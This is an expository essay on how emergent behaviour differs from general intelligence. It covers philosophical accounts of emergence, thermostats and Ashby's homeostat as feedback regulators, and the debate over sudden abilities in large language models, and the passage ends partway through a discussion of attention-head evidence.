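# Emergent behaviour and general intelligence: what tells them apart

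## What emergence and generality each mean

A whole shows emergence when it has properties or regularities that its parts lack and that can be described without tracking the parts. A flock of birds turns together although no bird steers it. A thermostat, a heater and a room together hold a temperature that none of them could hold alone. General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to handle many kinds of problems, including kinds that nobody planned for. People often mention the two together because the human mind seems to have both. It arises from neurons that understand nothing, and it handles a great variety of tasks.

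Emergence, however, concerns how a whole relates to its parts, while generality concerns how wide a range of problems a system can handle. On the rough definition above, one could test a system's generality by setting it problems, without examining its internal workings, though some stricter accounts do consider them. Knowing whether a system has an emergent property doesn't settle whether it is general, or vice versa, without a further argument connecting the two.

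### Loose, weak and strong emergence

The word "emergence" has at least three senses in philosophy and science, some much stricter than others. In the loosest sense, which *Aggregativity* (Wimsatt, 1997) attributes to most scientists, a property of a system is emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. The opposite is an aggregative property, for which the whole is just the sum of its parts. A clock's mass is aggregative because it stays the same when the clock is taken to pieces, while its timekeeping is emergent because the pieces no longer tell the time. Wimsatt's later work gives the genome as a biological example, because the arrangement of the genes affects how an organism develops. A property that is emergent in this sense can still be explained by the parts, as when a clockmaker explains timekeeping by the gears. A property can also be aggregative to some degree, or under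 one way of dividing up the system and not another.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, offered a much narrower definition. It applies to a system with many small parts and a rule that fixes how the states of those parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly and watching whether the state appears. The external conditions are the starting state plus whatever later enters from outside or happens by chance. The parts therefore fix everything about the whole, but there is no shortcut for deriving the large-scale state from them, and the work grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one wants to see.

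Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three of them were. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, throws out debris in all directions. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to tell whether it would grow for ever was to run it. It settles after 1,103 steps into a stable arrangement that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells, and that limit on its growth is a weakly emergent fact. Conway also proved that a suitable arrangement of Life cells can act as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any algorithm, so no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle.

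The philosopher David Chalmers uses the same term in a more psychological sense. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), a workshop paper that preceded his better-known 2006 chapter, *Strong and weak emergence*, he calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles of the lower level. His example also comes from cellular automata, the family of grid systems to which Life belongs. It is the glider, a five-cell pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The two definitions differ on the glider's motion. It may well surprise someone who knows only the rule, but it hardly needs a simulation, because anyone who has worked through one cycle by hand can say where a lone glider will be at any later time. Predicting whether a jumbled starting pattern will soon produce a glider usually does need one.

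Bedau's version looks better suited to comparing systems because it does not depend on what an observer expected. He insists that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would still have to simulate the system. But *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, a later defence of the idea, reports an objection from the philosopher Jessica Wilson and others that weak emergence, defined this way, concerns our knowledge rather than the world. If the critics are right, "emergent" partly describes the person doing the deriving, which makes it an even poorer guide to what the system can do.

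Strong emergence is a far bolder claim. Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces a similar criterion to C. D. Broad, who wrote in 1925 about wholes whose properties nobody could deduce from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. In his view, the state of the brain would still determine the experience, but through a fundamental law of nature that physics does not contain.

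Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". He is criticising the view that a whole has causal powers over its parts that are more than the sum of the parts' own powers, and he found almost no scientific work that used it. Chalmers's claim about consciousness does not require such powers, so the criticism only partly applies to it. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, draws nearly the same line, between a Weak form compatible with a purely physical world and a Strong form that is not, but she argues for a Strong kind of free will, which Chalmers does not list as strongly emergent. The disagreement probably matters less for general intelligence than it seems to, because Chalmers himself sees no compelling evidence of strong emergence outside consciousness. If he is right, a system's behaviour when given a problem is at most weakly emergent.

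### Whether calling intelligence emergent explains anything

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the word "emergent" does little except make people feel they have understood something. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), he takes the usual definition, on which high-level behaviour arises from the interaction of many low-level elements, and points out that it fits everything larger than a quark. Calling a market crash emergent therefore adds almost no information. Someone who learns that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" can likewise make no new predictions about minds. His test is to delete the adjective and see whether the sentence loses any meaning.

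Yudkowsky objects to the noun "emergence" when it is offered as an explanation in its own right, but not to the verb "emerges". He accepts the statement that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, because quantum electrodynamics supplies the details and anyone can judge that theory on its merits.

One defence of the word "emergent" is that it rules something out. DragonGod's LessWrong post, *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, compares it with "recursive". Knowing that a sorting algorithm is recursive doesn't tell you how to write it, but it narrows the search. Likewise, calling consciousness an emergent property of the brain predicts that single neurons are not conscious to any degree, and a conscious neuron would refute the claim. A commenter objected that, by this standard, having a mass of more than a kilogram is also an emergent property of a brain. Chalmers (1990), in *Thoughts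 on emergence*, had already made the same objection to defining emergence as a property that no part possesses, since this would make file cabinets and decks of cards emergent. Wimsatt's test excludes the kilogram example, because rearranging a brain does not change its mass, but it does not exclude the file cabinet. Another commenter recalled Yudkowsky's complaint from 2009 that people kept telling him the word had a useful meaning but gave a different meaning every time.

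A better reply comes from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), which accepts a claim of emergence only if a few variables can replace many detailed ones (a coarse-graining) and the shorter description still predicts the system. The standard example is a fluid. A molecular account has to follow the position and momentum of every particle, while fluid dynamics needs only a few bulk quantities. Calling flow emergent in this sense commits us to particular variables and equations, which could turn out to be wrong. This meets Yudkowsky's condition that the word be followed by a specific model.

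This claim is modest. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson stands by his earlier remark that moving to higher levels of description to predict things is how science normally works, and nothing fundamentally new. But the claim does have content, unlike the bare sentence "intelligence is emergent", which names no variables and is still empty, as Yudkowsky argued.

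This requirement also differs from Bedau's, which is that the whole be hard to derive from the parts, whereas Krakauer and colleagues require that the whole be easy to describe on its own terms. Often both hold. For most random Life grids, nobody can derive whether a glider will soon appear, but one can run many grids, measure how often it happens, and state the frequency as a simple statistical law. By contrast, one can find the final size of the R pentomino by simulation, but no obvious shorter description would have predicted it. So a reader who sees the word "emergent" has to check which of these properties the writer has shown.

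### Generality and the terms around it

A system's generality depends on how many problem classes it can handle, how different they are, and whether it can take on new ones. A problem class is a set of problems that one fixed method can solve. Sums of whole numbers form a problem class, for example, because column addition with carrying solves all of them. The size of a class doesn't make a system that handles it general. There are infinitely many sums, and a machine that gets every one right may be able to do nothing else.

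Universal competence means success at every possible task. It is a stronger property than generality, and no human has it. Transfer is the use of something acquired on one class of problems to learn or solve another. Krakauer and colleagues mention a biological example. Evolution organised groups of neurons into maps of physical space, and brains also use them to process non-spatial information.

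Scaffolding is any outside support for a problem-solver, such as notes, tools, memory, instructions or other agents. A student who takes an exam with a calculator and a page of formulas has scaffolding, and so does an AI model with a harness, the software through which it receives a task, keeps records and acts. Scaffolding complicates questions about both emergence and generality, because one has to decide whether the system is the student alone or the student with the calculator.

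Much of the recent argument concerns large language models. These are neural networks, made of many simple connected units, that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Researchers usually measure a model's abilities with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems and a method for scoring the answers.

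In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues gave "emergence" another meaning in work on benchmarks, using it for abilities that small models lack and large ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, where a model with six billion parameters got 1 per cent of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. They also note later work in which some of these jumps became smooth improvements when researchers scored the answers less crudely. They object that in the rest of science the word means neither suddenness nor surprise. Even if the jump in addition was real and the network did reorganise itself at that size, the result would still cover only a single problem class.

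### Crossing the two properties

Since the two properties are distinct, one can cross them and look for an example of each combination.

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | A flock of birds | A human brain |
| **Engineered, not emergent** | A calculator | Disputed: a system that handles a wide range of problems by sheer accumulation of methods |

In a flock, each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group. This lets the flock avoid obstacles together, and one can describe its path without following any particular bird, but the flock can do nothing beyond moving in this way.

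The calculator is a little harder to classify. It depends on how its parts are arranged, so Wimsatt's sense of emergence would put it in the top row. Krakauer and colleagues concede that any engineered device has to work at a level where the microscopic details stop mattering. They still don't class the calculator with emergence in nature, because its makers intended the behaviour it shows and built in each of its arithmetical methods.

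One definition that Chalmers tried out in 1990 counts a property as emergent if it was not one of the designer's goals. He noticed that if evolution is treated as a designer, whether human intelligence is emergent depends on what evolution's goal is taken to be. Intelligence is an emergent by-product if the goal was to get genes copied, but not if the goal was to produce strong, fast, clever animals. Chalmers regards both readings as legitimate, and humans can solve the same problems on either one.

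People disagree about the remaining cell. Krakauer and colleagues describe a limiting case in which training fits a model to every detail of the world separately, so that it neither forms nor needs a compact internal picture. Such a system might answer almost anything. Some would call it generally intelligent because of its answers, and others would call it an enormous calculator. The table does not show which view is right. But the flock is enough to show that we cannot infer how many kinds of problem a system can solve from the fact that its behaviour is emergent.

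## The view that regulation and intelligence differ only in degree

The flock example does not settle whether narrow behaviour differs in kind from general intelligence. Several scientists and philosophers have argued that simple control devices and human minds lie on one scale, though very far apart. Their favourite example is the thermostat, because everything it does is easy to follow.

### A thermostat with numbers

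A thermostat with a target of 20 °C turns a heater on when the room falls below 19.5 °C, turns it off when the room rises above 20.5 °C, and otherwise leaves the heater as it is. Suppose it is 5 °C outside, the room loses 0.2 °C an hour for every degree it is warmer than outdoors, and the heater alone would warm it by 9 °C an hour. Near 20 °C the room loses 3 °C an hour, so with the heater on it gains 6 °C an hour and crosses the one-degree band in ten minutes. With the heater off, it takes twenty minutes to fall back. The heater therefore runs a third of the time, and the temperature stays in the band.

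If the heater ran all the time, the room would settle at 50 °C, and if it never ran, at 5 °C. The sensor cannot warm anything. The whole loop keeps the temperature steady, with the room acting on the sensor, the sensor on the switch, the switch on the heater and the heater on the room. This is regulation, which means keeping a variable near a target by feedback.

If an open window doubles the rate of heat loss, the room takes twenty minutes to warm through the band and ten to cool. The heater then runs two-thirds of the time, but the temperature stays where it was. The loop compensates although nothing in it detects windows. If the window quadrupled the original loss, the loop could not fully compensate, and the room would settle at about 16 °C with the heater running continuously.

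Now suppose the window is shut and the heater is replaced with a cooler on the same switch. The cooler alone would lower the temperature by 3 °C an hour. Once the room drops below 19.5 °C, the switch turns the cooler on. The room gets colder, so the switch stays on, and the temperature ends up at −10 °C. The thermostat works exactly as before, but its response now makes the error worse.

Finally, the system would do nothing if asked to keep the humidity at 50 per cent, because it cannot sense or change moisture.

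Whether the thermostat's regulation is emergent depends on the definition. In the loosest sense it is, because the same parts no longer hold the temperature if someone moves the thermostat to another room. On Bedau's definition it is not, because we can derive what the system does without simulating it. The heater warms the room when the temperature is below the band, and the room cools with the heater off when it is above, so a temperature that leaves the band has to come back.

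### One scale from feedback to minds

An early source of the continuity view is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. They classify behaviour by what an observer can detect from outside, whatever the object is made of. Behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. They admit that this definition is vague, but it includes a torpedo that seeks its target and excludes a clock, which runs in an orderly way but towards no final state. They tie purpose to negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. The cooler on the heater's switch turned negative feedback into positive feedback, which adds to an error instead of correcting it.

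Rosenblueth and colleagues place prediction above simple feedback and divide it into orders. An amoeba merely follows a source, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. They suggest that other mammals may be confined to low orders and that humans can perhaps reach quite high ones. They do not discuss thermostats, but a thermostat would belong at the same level as the amoeba.

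This scale measures something real, but not generality. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the 1943 paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which was meant to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. That is second-order prediction by the stone-throwing standard, so a working predictor would rank above the cat, even though the cat can also find food, avoid dogs and learn its way around a new house.

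In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) calls it legitimate to say that a machine has beliefs if this conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. In his example, a thermostat can have three beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK). The beliefs arise from observation and lead to action that serves the goal. The thermostat has no other beliefs, including about whether the heat is on, and it does not believe that it believes anything.

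McCarthy concedes that all this is of "modest intellectual benefit", since we understand thermostats perfectly well without it. But it does capture what thermostats with different mechanisms have in common, and it helps in finding faults. When his own house overheated upstairs, he asked whether one of the thermostats wrongly believed that it was too cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, which prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water. He saw no reason to say that the system *knew* it couldn't shut the water off. A better system would check whether its actions had worked and adapt when they hadn't. The thermostat with the cooler doesn't do this either.

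Describing a system in terms of beliefs becomes more useful as its behaviour becomes harder to calculate. McCarthy imagines robots built inside Conway's Game of Life that know the rule of their world and its starting state. They could simulate their world, but only more slowly than it runs. No shortcut could work for every configuration, because a robot that had one could predict its own future and then do something else. McCarthy claims, without a proof, that a successful robot would have to predict the others by assuming that they do what they believe will achieve their goals. A thermostat is at the opposite extreme, because its behaviour is easy to calculate directly.

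The philosopher Daniel Dennett described what would have to be added to a thermostat to make its beliefs more like ours. A simple thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism with different attachments could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, we can grant it a belief that something is too much this or too much that. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye to spot shivering occupants, an ear for complaints, and enough geography to infer that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It could also buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without being reorganised, and its internal states are more definitely about heat and about this room. Dennett finds no single point at which a real representation of the world appears. He thinks we differ from the thermostat in degree,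 but so greatly that understanding its internal organisation gives us very little basis for understanding our own.

Dennett's additions give the thermostat's states richer meaning, but this alone does not make it general. A heating system that no longer fits any other job might have very rich beliefs about heating but be unable to do anything else. Some additions, such as a general-purpose eye, would widen what the system can do only if the rest of it could use them for other problems.

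The biologist Michael Levin offers a more practical scale in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022). He ranks systems by the easiest effective way to change their behaviour, and calls this an axis of persuadability. One has to alter a mechanical clock's parts, but one can change a thermostat's target without rewiring it, train a dog with rewards, and give a person a reason. Levin holds that we must place a system on the scale by testing which methods predict and control it best, rather than by looking at its materials or ancestry. This at least makes the continuity view testable. Like the other scales, though, it doesn't directly measure how many kinds of problem a system can solve.

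### Ashby's homeostat

In the 1940s, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that could change its own wiring when its feedback went wrong, which no thermostat can do. His homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. The position of each magnet controlled a current that pushed on the other magnets. Some of the connections ran through a uniselector, a stepping switch with 25 positions, each of which gave the connection a different strength or direction. Ashby chose these values at random.

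As long as the magnets stayed near the centre, the switches did not move. If a magnet strayed too far, its switch stepped to the next position, which changed the wiring. If the magnets did not settle under the new wiring, the switch stepped again. Principia Cybernetica, an online reference work, describes these as stepwise changes of structure that end only when the machine's behaviour keeps the critical variable within limits. The homeostat had two loops, a fast one among the magnets and a slow one that altered the fast one. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

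Strix Research's *Ashby Design for a Brain*, an online retelling of the book in which Ashby described the machine, describes a demonstration with three units. Unit 1 drives unit 2 through a uniselector, unit 2 drives unit 3 through a connection that the operator can reverse by hand, and unit 3 drives unit 1 in the opposite direction. When the operator pushes unit 1's magnet down, the effect passes through units 2 and 3 and returns to unit 1 as an upward push, so the magnets settle.

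Then the operator reverses the connection from 2 to 3. A downward push on unit 1 now returns as another downward push, and the magnets swing away from the centre. This is the same fault as the cooler on the heater's switch. Strix Research recounts that the uniselector between units 1 and 2 steps through its positions until one of them restores stability. Two reversals in a loop cancel each other, so the uniselector must have reversed its own connection to make up for the operator's, without any information about which connection had changed.

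A thermostat built on this principle could cope with the cooler, at least on a hot day. It would keep changing its wiring until the cooler came on above the target and went off below it. It still couldn't control humidity, because no rewiring of its existing parts would let it sense moisture.

If the operator in this demonstration restores the original hand-controlled connection, the uniselector's correction makes the loop unstable again. The uniselector then has to search again, because the machine has not stored the setting that worked before. Yet Ashby claims in the preface to *Design for a Brain* (1952) that a nervous system's adaptation tends to improve as it has more encounters with its environment, though he warns that this summary is too brief to be accurate.

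Ashby held that adaptations can accumulate only if the system is not fully joined, so that one part can change without disturbing what the others have learned. He thought it would be a mistake to keep adding cross-connections, as physiologists often recommended. An entry in the index to his journal for 1956 records a proof that the learning parts must be separate, which he thought better than the one in his book.

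Adaptation can be much faster when a system can adjust its parts separately. Suppose an adaptation needs ten switches to be right, and each has an even chance of being right after a random step. If all ten must be right on the same trial, the search takes 1,024 trials on average. If each switch can be tested alone and then left in place, the search takes about two trials per switch, or twenty in all. A system that separates its parts can also keep an old solution while it looks for a new one, and one can test for this difference.

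### Whether a good regulator must contain a model

A theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby seems to support the continuity view because it connects regulation with knowledge. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argue that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two match in structure. They conclude that a brain must also make models, insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently. If this is right, even a thermostat has a very small model of the world, and minds have bigger ones.

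The theorem proves less than its title suggests. It treats a regulator as something that chooses a response in each state of the system, and the state and response together determine the outcome. The best regulator makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which the proof measures by entropy, a quantity that is zero when the outcome is always the same. If a regulator sometimes gives different responses in the same state, with different outcomes, it could always lower the entropy by shifting towards whichever outcome is already more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state, and the simplest such regulator uses only one response in each state to produce it. Its response is then a function of the state, and "model" here means only that function.

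John Wentworth made this criticism in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). A regulator's response can be a trivial function of the system's state, such as a constant. Suppose the weather is either mild or cold, and a room reaches 20 °C with the heater on low in mild weather or on high in cold weather. A regulator that matches the setting to the weather produces an outcome with zero entropy, and its responses reflect the weather. Now suppose the room also has a chiller that brings it to 0 °C in either weather. A regulator that always runs the chiller also produces an outcome with zero entropy, so it counts as equally successful even though the room is freezing. Its constant response contains no information about the weather.

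In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator must also store information from its observations, using limited memory, before it learns which of many goals it will have to serve. If the goals are varied enough, the stored information has to amount to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the observations. That is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model. The requirement comes from the variety of goals, so it doesn't apply to a thermostat with one target.

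### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argues that anyone who attributes beliefs to thermostats has lost sight of what a science of the mind must explain. He quotes McCarthy's remark about thermostats while attacking the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. Searle argues that a science of the mind must distinguish mental systems from non-mental ones by differences in the systems themselves. Otherwise an observer could treat hurricanes as minds and people as mindless. Human beliefs can be nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and "the hunk of metal on the wall" is not even a candidate for beliefs like these. If it had them, minds would be everywhere, and we could not explain what separates minds from thermostats and livers.

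McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that this was a misunderstanding, since he had never said that all machinery has beliefs. He would ascribe beliefs only where doing so best expresses what somebody knows about a system and meets conditions such as those in his earlier paper. A parent can usefully tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot. McCarthy compared thermostats to 0 and 1 in the number system. Nobody would need numbers if collections never had more than one member, but leaving out the simplest cases would make the theory worse.

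McCarthy and Dennett both reply to the charge that mind is everywhere. McCarthy sets conditions that favour the most economical ascription, which gives no beliefs to a stone, and he finds it hard to ascribe any to a car, although a car is more complicated than a thermostat. Dennett similarly argues that we could say a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, but that this predicts nothing we didn't already know.

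Searle's demand that the difference lie in the systems themselves is harder to meet, since McCarthy's test refers to what somebody knows. Dennett answers that we can choose whether to describe a system in terms of beliefs, but that whether the description predicts well is an objective fact. This seems right as far as it goes, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks a belief is more than a useful description. Searle says openly that he gives no argument for his claim that thermostats have no beliefs.

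For general intelligence, the dispute about belief matters less than Searle's complaint about explanation. Both he and McCarthy could agree that the thermostat controls only temperature. Anyone who claims that general intelligence is simply more of what a thermostat has would still need to specify what there is more of. The answers above include order of prediction, richness of belief and ease of persuasion, which may rank systems differently.

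### Criteria along a continuum

A useful criterion can separate regulation from intelligence even if they lie on a continuum. A swimming pool can deepen gradually, but there is still a fact about where a particular child can stand. The criterion has to pick out a difference that matters for some purpose, and it can leave borderline cases. McCarthy took this approach. In a draft on the psychology of machines, McCarthy (1983) rejects a yes-or-no view of mind and considers mental qualities one at a time. Yet in 1979 he had said what general intelligence would require that the limited programs of his day lacked. His requirements included general models of changing situations and knowledge of how to obtain information, neither of which is met by the thermostat to which he ascribes beliefs.

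The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed another dividing line in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those actions. They belong together because in each case the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. A thermostat would fail this test, because one simple mechanism explains every movement of its switch. The test separates flexible pursuit of a goal from a fixed reaction, though an animal could pass it with food as its only goal.

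Another possible criterion is whether a system can take up new goals. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper on AI assistants, Ferreira (2026) grants that feedback explains how a system approaches a target once the target is active, but argues that it does not explain how one of several possible targets comes to matter. The homeostat could find new ways to keep its magnets near the centre but could not adopt a different goal.

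The continuity view is probably right that no sharp break separates regulation from intelligence, but we still need a criterion of generality. The three disturbances already distinguish some systems from others. A thermostat can handle the open window, a homeostat can also handle a reversed connection, and neither can handle a new kind of problem such as humidity. Dennett gives a reason to doubt that adding more of the same parts would be enough to achieve generality. In his experience, giving such designs a tenth more inputs, or a tenth more behaviour to control, tends to multiply their internal complexity many times over. Since the brain is finite yet keeps learning new behaviours and theories, he concludes that it must rely on some compact principles of representation that it can extend almost without limit.

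## The view that intelligence is compact structure reused across problems

Dennett's guess that the brain relies on compact principles it can keep extending resembles Krakauer and colleagues' account of intelligence. They define emergent intelligence as "the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems". They add that in people, analogy often links these coarse-grainings, so someone can solve a new problem by making a small, well-chosen change to an old idea. On this view, a system's intelligence depends on how it arrives at its answers, as well as on whether it answers many kinds of question correctly.

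### The calculator and the inverse square law

A pocket calculator has efficient, compact methods but no way of reusing them on new problems. Krakauer and colleagues mention the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by adding up powers, and CORDIC, which finds sines and cosines by repeated shifts and additions. They don't call the calculator intelligent, because it cannot draw analogies between its methods or modify one of them to gain a new ability. With small changes, CORDIC also produces logarithms and square roots, but it was people who noticed this and made the changes.

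Krakauer and colleagues' contrasting example is the inverse square law. Anything that spreads evenly from a point has to cover a sphere, whose area grows with the square of the distance, so at twice the distance the effect is a quarter as strong. Physicists use this one idea for gravity, electric forces and sound. Going from gravity to electricity takes little more than replacing masses with charges and allowing for repulsion. Krakauer and colleagues call explaining more and more phenomena with a modest set of ideas doing "more with less". Doing "more with more" means adding new ideas to explain additional phenomena. They say that a gifted mathematician does more with less, usually with rather poor calculators.

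Addition shows the difference on a small scale. One machine might store the answer to every sum of two numbers below 1,000, which takes a million entries. Another might store only the hundred sums of two single digits, plus the rule for carrying. Both add numbers below 1,000 correctly. To add numbers below a million, the first machine would need a trillion entries, while the second would need nothing new. To switch to base eight, we would have to rewrite most of the first machine's table but only the single-digit sums in the second. To be intelligent in this sense, a machine would also have to make such changes itself.

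Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that human expertise is also mostly "more with more", but this does not change what the distinction means.

### The conditions for emergence

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions for emergence, in addition to a coarse-graining that still predicts the system. They say the term typically applies when at least some of the five hold.

Scaling means that adding more components of the same general kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description. Criticality means that the organisation changes abruptly when some quantity passes a threshold, as when water freezes. Compression means that the system itself uses a condensed representation to work more accurately or with fewer resources. A scientist's ability to describe the system briefly is not enough. Novel bases are basic elements that the system discovers and combines, much as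 a few dozen letters can spell any word. Generalisation means that what the system acquired on one task helps it with different ones.

Water can meet the conditions of scaling and criticality, although it solves no problems. Only the generalisation condition concerns the range of a system's abilities, and a system can be emergent without meeting it. This allows a distinction between emergent capability and emergent intelligence. A network that formed a compact internal model of addition and used it to add would have an emergent capability. To have emergent intelligence, it would have to use such models economically across many problems.

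Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of order. In "knowledge-out" systems, simple parts that follow simple rules produce complex behaviour. A quartz crystal produces a voltage under pressure, although its atoms were neither designed nor selected to do this. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of the order comes from a complex environment through evolution, learning or training. Even a flock is a knowledge-in system, because evolution shaped how the birds respond to one another.

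This distinction affects what counts as evidence of emergence. When identical molecules form a pattern, it must come from their interactions. But training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually, using text in which people have already described much of the world. The model may therefore give an impressive answer only because training put it there. Krakauer and colleagues accept that knowledge-in systems, such as brains, can be emergent. But they think that outward behaviour cannot establish emergence, and that researchers have to find both the detailed mechanism inside the system and the few variables that summarise it.

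### The dispute over sudden abilities

Most claims of emergence in language models have been based on outward behaviour. Wei, Tay and colleagues made the best-known claim in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). In their plots, accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems stays near zero while training computation grows by several orders of magnitude, then rises sharply at 13 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. In another test, models judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and OpenAI suggested that the model's design might be at fault. A model of the same broad design with 540 billion parameters later beat chance.

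The figures of 1, 8 and 80 per cent for three-digit addition are for GPT-3 and appear in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). The paper gives the first figure as "less than 1%" for models below six billion parameters.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each digit right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵.

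| Each digit right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising accuracy per digit from 50 to 60 per cent adds about five points to the score for whole answers, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent adds 26. The score for whole answers therefore barely rises at first and then jumps, even though the number of wrong digits falls steadily.

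We can use the same reasoning to estimate GPT-3's per-digit accuracy from its scores. If every answer had three digits, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent per digit. The first gain came from roughly doubling the model's size and the second from multiplying it by 13, so the improvement per digit doesn't look like a sudden leap.

The formula is only approximate, though, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the digits are not really independent. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the original GPT-3 paper, reports that the largest model scored about 25 per cent on four-digit sums and 10 per cent on five-digit ones. If it had kept getting 93 per cent of digits right, it would have scored about 75 and 70 per cent, so longer sums apparently made each digit harder to get right.

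Schaeffer and colleagues also tested their explanation. They rescored GPT-3's answers on two arithmetic tasks by token edit distance, the number of tokens (here mostly digits) that one would have to change, add or delete to correct an answer. The jumps became smooth improvements. Testing with more questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for nearly correct answers. They also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

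Wei and colleagues had warned that all-or-nothing scoring could make gradual progress look sudden, but they doubted that this was the whole explanation. Later critics questioned the score proposed to replace it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. On a word-unscrambling test, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance hardly distinguished easy questions from hard ones.

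*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also reports that some jumps, on two exam-style benchmarks, remain when researchers use a more gradual score, the probability that a model gives to the right answer. These jumps occur when the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, falls below a certain level, so they mark a stage of learning rather than a particular model size.

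A 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues describe, may reconcile the two sides. Zhao and colleagues trained at least 200 small networks of each size on counting and addition, starting each from different random parameters. Near the threshold, the networks split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the proportion that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A researcher who trains only one network of each size may therefore see either a jump or a gentle slope, depending on chance.

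The sudden curve can still be the important one in practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that can't do it at all.

Krakauer and colleagues think that whether an ability is emergent depends on whether the network has reorganised itself in a way that allows a simpler description. The shape of the performance curve cannot, in their view, settle this. A program may do nothing useful until its programmer adds the last control loop, and then work perfectly, but the jump doesn't make its performance emergent.

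### Evidence from inside the networks

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a reorganisation in Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved at many points in training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each. One task was to continue a sequence that had begun to repeat. The ability to do this appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs, and some of the smaller models never acquired it.

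The change coincided with new patterns in the attention heads, the components that control how much each earlier word contributes to predicting the next. One head began linking each item with the one before it, and another began copying the item that had followed the current one last time. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first saved copy of the model that could do the task and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one did.

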